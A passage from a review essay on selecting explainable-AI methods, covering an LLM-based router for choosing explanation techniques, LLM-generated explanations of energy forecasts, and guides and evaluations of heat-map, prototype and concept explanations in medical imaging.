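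The next premises are that people express their uncertainty in ordinary language, as a query q (2a), but that conventional interfaces accept only a choice of technique, ê (2b). Somebody therefore has to translate q into ê (conclusion 2). This may be the user, who picks from a menu, or a developer, who has built in a single technique.

Finally, Vlases and Morrison hold that one can't assume people have the skill to do this reliably (3). They conclude that the translation is unreliable (conclusion 3), which creates the selection problem:

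ê ∉ E\*(ω).

The chosen technique is not one that would have helped. For example, if the bank's website gives the applicant only a list of feature influences, the applicant gets an explanation but still doesn't know what to change.

One proposed solution is a router, a language model that classifies the user's question and runs a suitable technique. The system must accept ordinary language, do the translation from question to technique itself, and return adequate techniques. The example system uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose among four techniques for medical images. Its interface has a "Smart" mode for the router, and users who know what they want can pick a technique directly.

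### Where the argument is weak

Conclusion 1 fits the evidence from HIVE and the no free lunch theorem. The weakest step is from premise 3 to conclusion 3. If we can't assume that people choose well, they might choose badly, but it doesn't follow that they do. Vlases and Morrison support the step with reports that some categories in the question bank are hard to tell apart, and with a typology of ways explanations fail to match users' expectations. They acknowledge that researchers still need to investigate whether users' choices are unreliable, and to what extent.

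Many respondents to the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues had chosen a method for its popularity or ease of use, which is some indirect evidence for the premise. But a method chosen for these reasons can still be adequate, so the survey doesn't show how often ê falls outside E\*(ω).

Measuring this would be difficult, because E\*(ω) is by definition the set of techniques that would actually help. Researchers would have to test several techniques on people with the same uncertainty to find out which ones belong in it. The router needs the same information in advance. Vlases and Morrison suggest basing it on question types like those in the question bank, but that would only automate Liao and colleagues' table. If the table is wrong about which explanation answers a why question, the router will probably repeat the mistake for every user who asks one.

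The router also receives less information than it needs. If a loan applicant and a loan officer both type "Why was this application rejected?", the router gets the same x, y and q from both, but the applicant needs a counterfactual and the loan officer needs prototypes. Any rule that returns one technique from these inputs must fail one of them. Vlases and Morrison recognise that a query may express the user's uncertainty badly, and they suggest that the system could ask about the user's goal before it chooses. This seems to be the best argument for a language model over a fixed tree, since the model could keep asking questions until it can distinguish the two cases.

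E\*(ω) may also be empty. For example, the doctor in the hospital project could not use any of the usual techniques to find out whether a treatment would lower a patient's risk. The three requirements don't cover this case, and a router that always picks the closest match would give her an answer to a different question. The router would need an option to return no explanation, like the question marks in IBM's tree.

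Vlases and Morrison list comparing the router with a plain presentation of the same techniques as an immediate next step. The plain version could do well because, with only four techniques, a developer could label the buttons "Show which areas mattered" or "Show what would change the result", which users could understand without technical vocabulary. A router has a clearer advantage when there are dozens of techniques, or when users don't yet know what they want to ask.

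Neither version checks whether the selected technique works on the network. A "why" question about an image might lead to Grad-CAM, which Nishankar and colleagues found misleading on EfficientViT. The router would have to use a benchmark or run its own tests to avoid this.

### When a language model writes the explanation

A language model can also put the output of an explanation method into words. In *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of this process affect the quality of the text. They had language models explain forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity use, varying the forecasting model (four kinds), the explanation method (SHAP, LIME or none), the language model (three), the prompt (eight styles) and the week (three). Leaving out combinations that didn't apply, they had 660 explanations.

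Two language models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored each text from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance to lay users, relevance to experts, and helpfulness. The table gives the average of all four scores and the score for expert relevance. The figures for the explanation methods leave out SARIMAX, a classical statistical model tested without SHAP or LIME.

| What varied | Option | Average score | Expert relevance |
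|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation method | SHAP | 4.28 | 3.97 |
| | LIME | 4.28 | 3.94 |
| | None | 4.24 | 3.78 |
| Language model | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.66 | 4.45 |
| | GPT-4o | 4.29 | 3.95 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 3.90 | 3.39 |

The best and worst language models differed by 0.76 points, compared with a difference of 0.04 points between using SHAP or LIME and using neither. Using SHAP or LIME significantly improved only expert relevance. The explanation method accounted for about 2% of the variation in that score, and the language model for about 50%.

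A framework that delivers its explanations as text therefore has to choose and test the language model too. The study is also a reason not to compare SHAP with LIME by rating texts made from them, since good or bad writing can hide the difference. The ranking of the language models matters less, because all three are old by now and the top-ranked one, DeepSeek-R1, was also one of the judges. Lukassen and colleagues averaged the two judges' scores to limit the bias from a model judging its own texts.

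None of the four scores measures faithfulness to the forecasting model, so the results don't show that SHAP and LIME are unnecessary. The judges checked accuracy only against the prompt, and were told not to penalise a text for omitting anything the prompt did not contain. Without SHAP values, a language model could guess that high use last week had raised the forecast, and nothing in the prompt would contradict it.

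In one example from the paper, the text reads well but explains little. The forecast is 175.4 kWh, 23.4 kWh above the baseline, but the five SHAP values in the prompt add up to only 5.4 kWh (our calculation). The four earlier weeks missing from the list would have to account for the other 18 kWh. The text calls last week's use, which added 12 kWh, the main driver and doesn't mention the gap. It also suggests that autumn weather may reduce the need for heating or cooling, although the SHAP value shows only that the week of the year lowered the forecast.

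The study does little to help someone choose between types of explanation, since SHAP and LIME both return a list of feature influences. Lukassen and colleagues did not test counterfactuals, prototypes or images, and they did not use a language model to select a method. They point out that they measured the quality of the texts, not their usefulness. A better test of what SHAP adds would be to give people texts written with and without it, change last week's electricity use, and ask them to predict the new forecast.

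## Medical imaging: guides to choosing a method within one field

A guide to medical imaging can rule out methods more easily than a general decision tree or question bank, because the data, the usual networks and the users vary less. The guides still leave several candidates for most questions, and a test on two kinds of scan found no heat-map method good enough for clinical use.

### Five questions about a tissue slide

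Computational pathology uses AI to analyse digital tissue scans, which can have billions of pixels. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 studies. They recommend choosing a method based on which of five questions is being asked, the network's architecture, and whether the setting is research, a regulatory submission or a clinic.

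| Question | Recommended methods | Advice on checking and use |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the model focus? | CAM or Grad-CAM; attention maps for networks with attention; LIME or RISE if the network's internals are inaccessible | Compare with regions that experts have outlined, on several scanners |
| How much did each feature contribute? | LRP, Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT; xMIL-LRP for networks that combine patches; SHAP for measured features such as cell density | Insertion and deletion tests, or ROAR |
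| Does this region truly influence the decision? | Occlusion or RISE | Use realistic changes, such as blurring |
| Why did the model decide this way? | SHAP, TCAV, vision-language models, prototypes or counterfactuals | Compare the model's concepts with expert annotations |
| What would flip the prediction? | Counterfactuals, prototypes or trust scores | Set similarity thresholds separately for each hospital and scanner |

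ROAR removes the pixels an explanation ranks highest, retrains the network without them and measures the drop in accuracy. "Prototypes" here mostly means similar training cases that software looks up afterwards, not the learned parts of ProtoPNet.

The table contains no clustering method. Innani and colleagues say the field still needs automated concept discovery, which is what ACE does.

### Following one classifier through the guide

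Suppose a hospital has a network that labels prostate biopsy slides as low-grade or high-grade cancer. A slide is too large to process at once, so the software cuts it into patches. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers, gives each patch an attention weight, and classifies the slide from the weighted combination of the lists. This design, called multiple instance learning, is popular because training needs only one label per slide.

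A pathologist who asks where the network focused would get an attention map. This takes almost no extra computation, since the network already computes the weights. But a high weight doesn't prove that a patch affected the result, and the weights can reflect differences between scanners or stains. The hospital should therefore compare the map with regions that pathologists have outlined.

The hospital would use xMIL-LRP to find out how much each patch contributed. This method extends LRP through the step that combines the patches. Innani and colleagues advise against SHAP for this kind of network because the numbers that describe a patch have no meaning for a pathologist.

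The hospital would test whether a group of glands influenced the label by covering them in the image and running the network again. Real tissue contains nothing that looks like a black square, so the software should replace the glands with neighbouring tissue or blur them.

The *why* question leaves the most choice, with four kinds of method remaining after SHAP is ruled out. TCAV would suit a pathologist who wants to know whether the network responds to cribriform glands, a sieve-like pattern found in some aggressive prostate cancers, but someone would first have to collect examples of the pattern. Showing the pathologist similar past cases wouldn't require this step. Innani and colleagues don't rank these two methods.

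When the classification of a slide is uncertain, the choice of method depends on why. If a small change to the slide would flip the label, a counterfactual can show that change. If the most similar training slides have conflicting labels, showing them reveals the ambiguity. If nothing in the training data resembles the slide, a trust score, which measures the distance to labelled examples, should give a warning.

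The network's architecture matters most when access is limited. If the classifier were a commercial product with hidden internals, the hospital could not use attention maps, xMIL-LRP or TCAV, but could still use LIME, RISE and occlusion.

The setting mainly changes how much evidence the hospital needs. Innani and colleagues propose that regulators accept a visual check for low-risk uses such as pre-screening slides, require faithfulness metrics for moderate-risk uses, and require several methods and tests across hospitals for high-risk ones. LRP, Integrated Gradients and RISE often take hours per slide, which is a practical obstacle.

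They also recommend reporting at least one gradient-based and one perturbation-based method together. They consider the evidence stronger if both highlight the same glands, and otherwise suspect an artefact of one method or ambiguous reasoning by the network. But the methods can disagree even when both are right. For example, if either of two tumours is enough for a high-grade label, covering one doesn't change the prediction, while xMIL-LRP may assign relevance to both.

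### An earlier guide for health care

*The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020) proposes a three-step guide. The developer first decides how important explainability is compared with predictive performance. If explainability doesn't matter, the developer can use the most accurate model. If it is essential, the developer should use a model that people can read directly, such as a small set of rules.

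If explainability is only somewhat important, the second step is to check whether a complex model performs better than a readable one. If it doesn't, the readable model is preferable. Markus and colleagues cite a readable pneumonia model that let researchers spot and correct a false pattern, in which asthma appeared to lower the risk of death.

If the complex model does perform better, the third step is to choose between fidelity and ease of understanding. Fidelity matters more for checking a model or discovering something new, so Markus and colleagues recommend a simpler model that imitates the complex one for these purposes. Attributions or examples are a better fit when a doctor has to justify a decision to a patient or colleague, because the explanation then needs to be easy to understand more than it needs fidelity.

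The third step is not entirely clear, because Markus and colleagues class LIME as an imitating model and SHAP as an attribution method. A developer who wants fidelity could therefore end up with LIME, and one who wants an easily understood explanation could end up with SHAP, even though both methods produce a list of feature influences.

The second step is the most useful for the prostate classifier. The hospital would compare the network with a simple model that predicts the grade from the size of the nuclei, the number of dividing cells and the density of the glands. If the simple model were as accurate, the hospital might not need an explanation method. The five pathology questions do not include this comparison because they apply to a network that has already been chosen.

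Innani and colleagues add most of the detail needed after that point. Markus and colleagues recommend classes of explanation, not particular methods. Their classification of post hoc methods covers only model-agnostic ones, so it leaves out Grad-CAM, LRP and TCAV. They also found no metrics for evaluating example-based explanations, though researchers have since developed some, including ProtoScore.

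### Sixteen heat-map methods on brain and knee scans

In *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2022) proposed five criteria based partly on a study with 30 neurosurgeons. The first two are for choosing the type of explanation.

- Understandability: clinicians can follow the explanation without technical knowledge.
- Clinical relevance: it fits the way they reason about a case.
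- Truthfulness: it reflects what the network computes.
- Informative plausibility: it looks reasonable when the network is right and unreasonable when the network is wrong.
- Computational efficiency: it arrives soon enough to use.

Truthfulness comes before informative plausibility, because a doctor can't detect the network's mistakes from an explanation that misrepresents the network.

Jin and colleagues tested 16 heat-map methods on two tasks. One network graded brain tumours called gliomas from four types of MRI image, and another looked for tears in the meniscus, a piece of knee cartilage, in images from three viewing angles. The researchers trained five versions of each network.

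The first truthfulness test was a deletion test with a control. For each heat map, the researchers removed the parts it marked as most important first and measured the area under the performance curve. They then subtracted this area from the area for a randomly shuffled version of the same map. A score of 0 means the map did no better than its shuffled copy.

The second test compared the importance the heat map gave to each type of image, or each viewing angle, with how much the network's performance depended on that type or angle. Scores range from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for a reversed order.

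The third used artificial brain scans in which only one type of image mattered to the network. The score, from 0 to 1, is higher when more of the heat map falls on the tumour in that image.

| Method | Deletion, brain | Deletion, knee | Image importance, brain | Image importance, knee | Artificial tumours | Seconds per brain scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.53 | −0.04 | 0.57 | −0.44 | 0.49 | 2 |
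| LIME | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 449 |
| Shapley Value Sampling | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 2,205 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.48 | −0.05 | 0.72 | −0.43 | 0.03 | 14 |
| Occlusion | 0.21 | −0.01 | 0.58 | −0.32 | 0.22 | 1,713 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | −0.04 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 67 |

Success on the brain deletion test did not predict success on the knee deletion test, as the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.24, which was consistent with chance. SmoothGrad was the best method for identifying the important type of brain image, but it tended to reverse the order on the knee and almost completely missed the artificial tumours. "Medical imaging" is evidently too broad a category for a single recommendation, and "MRI" may be too broad as well.

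To test informative plausibility, the researchers scored how well each heat map matched the regions that people had outlined, and compared the scores for correct and incorrect predictions. Occlusion showed the largest difference on the brain scans, with a median score of 0.55 for correct predictions and 0.24 for incorrect ones. But the scores overlapped so much that a doctor could not reliably use them to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. On the knee scans, the median was 0.20 for both.

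Jin and colleagues concluded that the heat maps were understandable, only partly relevant and mostly fast enough, but failed on truthfulness and informative plausibility. They were only partly relevant because a heat map shows where to look but not what is wrong there. One neurosurgeon asked, "why were these very specific components important?"

The failure on truthfulness is clearer for the knee than for the brain, where the deletion score of about 0.5 is well above that of a shuffled map. The researchers also acknowledge that no benchmark defines a passing score. Even the knee result may be partly due to the test itself. In the plotted example, the network's performance stayed fairly high through much of the removal, whether the software removed the most important parts first or removed parts at random. When a network is that insensitive to missing parts, the deletion test is unlikely to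 identify a good heat map.

### When the right answer is "none"

A framework that only ranks methods, as AutoXAI does, would still have recommended one for the knee network. On the deletion test, it would have picked LIME, Kernel SHAP or Shapley Value Sampling, which all scored 0.00, no better than their shuffled copies.

The consequences could be serious because doctors use explanations to decide whether to follow the network's advice. Jin and colleagues warn that a doctor may reject correct advice because the explanation method produced a strange heat map, or accept wrong advice because the heat map looks convincing.

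A framework should therefore apply minimum standards before it ranks any methods. For heat maps, an obvious standard is that a method must score better than a shuffled map, though passing this test isn't enough to justify clinical use. The required margin depends on how much harm a mistake could do, so clinicians would have to help set it.

Developers may still be able to use the network if the framework's answer is "none". Markus and colleagues point out that developers can test some desirable qualities directly, for example by validating the model on patients from other hospitals. Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, who considered accuracy and generalisability essential for AI-based cancer biomarkers but explainability only recommended. The framework could also suggest a different type of explanation, such as the one the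 neurosurgeons' comments pointed to, which combines the location of a feature with a description of what is wrong there.

### Ten clinicians with the same explanations

A method that is good for the application may still not suit every clinician. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head. They normally do this by measuring the head, so estimating by eye was new to them.

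Each participant judged 65 images in each of three stages, held at least a day apart. In the first stage, they had no help. In the second, they saw a network's estimate, given as a range of about two weeks. In the third, they also saw its explanation, which came from a modified ProtoPNet and showed regions of the image beside similar regions of training images, with heat maps. The researchers simplified the network so that four prototypes covered 80% of its reasoning on average, up from 42%.

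The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the network's estimate, and to 14.3 with the explanation. The second improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The network's own average error was 9.4 days, so participants would have done better on average by copying its estimates.

The average also doesn't show the large differences between participants. In the third stage, errors fell for six people and rose for four, with changes ranging from 7.1 days lower to 4.6 days higher. The table shows four participants and the share of their estimates that were within the network's range.

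| Participant | Change in error with explanations | Agreement without explanations | Agreement with explanations | Comment on the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.1 days | 49% | 98% | "improved my level of trust and understanding" |
| 1 | −7.1 days | 29% | 37% | "on occasions, it was completely off" |
| 6 | +0.4 days | 100% | 100% | "I did not find them particularly useful" |
| 8 | +4.4 days | 97% | 69% | "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" |

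Nicolson and colleagues distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. They measured reliance as

(first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − network's estimate).

If a sonographer first estimates 200 days, the network predicts 220 and the sonographer changes to 213, the sonographer has moved 13/20 = 0.65 of the way to the network's prediction. The average was also 0.65 without explanations and rose to 0.71 with them, which was not a significant change.

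More reliance on the network helps only when its estimates are better than the participant's. The researchers therefore called reliance appropriate when a participant moved towards a network estimate that was better than their own first estimate, or did not move towards one that was no better. Reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, again not a significant difference. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, which was also not significant. Participants did become a little more confident in their own estimates.

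Some of the variation between individuals is probably noise, and practice may explain part of the improvement because everyone completed the stages in the same order. But chance alone probably doesn't explain a rise of 49 percentage points in one person's agreement and a fall of 28 in another's.

### One recommendation for everyone

A framework that recommends one method per application would give Participants 0 and 8 the same explanation. It could include a prediction of who would benefit, but Nicolson and colleagues found nothing that predicted this. Age, experience and earlier opinions about AI were all unrelated to the change in error, although ten people are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

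The change in error did correlate with whether participants said afterwards that the explanations had helped (−0.74). A hospital could therefore try the explanations on past cases with known answers and let each clinician keep them or turn them off. It would still have to measure the errors, because clinicians' opinions can be wrong. Participant 9, for example, found the explanations interesting but had the largest increase in error.

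Nicolson and colleagues see personalisation as only one option. They suggest that responses may vary because the explanations don't fit the way clinicians think, in which case a better format or training could make responses more uniform. None of the participants had used heat maps to analyse images before. If the researchers are right, one recommendation per application might work, but it would have to cover the display and training as well as the method.

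### Comparative evidence and expert judgement

Markus and colleagues based their guide almost entirely on judgement. They reviewed the literature without a systematic search and describe the guide as a proposal that still needs testing in practice.

The pathology recommendations draw on many more studies, but Innani and colleagues chose a narrative review because the studies differed too much to compare. They report that pathology has no shared benchmark for explanations and that most researchers judge heat maps by eye. Some of their advice follows from how the methods work, such as not using Grad-CAM on a network whose internals are hidden. Their advice on which method suits which question is expert opinion, and they report no trial of whether pathologists who follow it make better decisions.

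The same is true of a flowchart by de Vries, Zwezerijnen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in radiology and nuclear medicine*. They reviewed 75 studies of MRI, CT and PET scans and found that researchers rarely checked the quality of the explanations, which made systematic comparison difficult.

Jin and colleagues provide the strongest comparative evidence of the four, but only for choosing among heat maps. They chose heat maps after consulting one neurosurgeon and considering which techniques were available. The later study with 30 neurosurgeons tested heat maps but did not compare them with prototypes or concepts.

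Direct comparisons between types of explanation remain rare. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of these, 37 included attribution methods, 11 included examples and 6 included concepts. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias.

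They found no single best method. Heat maps often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but in the better studies they rarely improved decisions. In one of those studies, 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate alone and 87.7% accurate with a network's predictions. Adding SmoothGrad heat maps raised accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant increase. Explanations based on examples or concepts had more promising results, but fewer studies tested them. The most rigorous comparison found that counterfactuals beat LIME and LRP on understanding, trust and satisfaction, though its 118 participants were not medical experts.

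Prostate MRI comes closest to a comparison of explanation types within one application. In two studies with ten radiologists each, attribution methods got poor ratings or did not improve lesion detection. In a third study, seven radiologists understood and trusted interactive concept-based explanations, and scored lesions more accurately with them. A guide to prostate MRI could suggest trying concept-based explanations first, but the studies had different designs, so the advantage may not come from the type of explanation alone.

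Newer work addresses some of these weaknesses. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, published in 2025, lists 14 items for developers to report, which should make future studies easier to compare. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) set out to recruit at least 30 medical professionals to compare visual, textual and combined explanations. They found only one earlier study that evaluated combined explanations, and it had five physicians.
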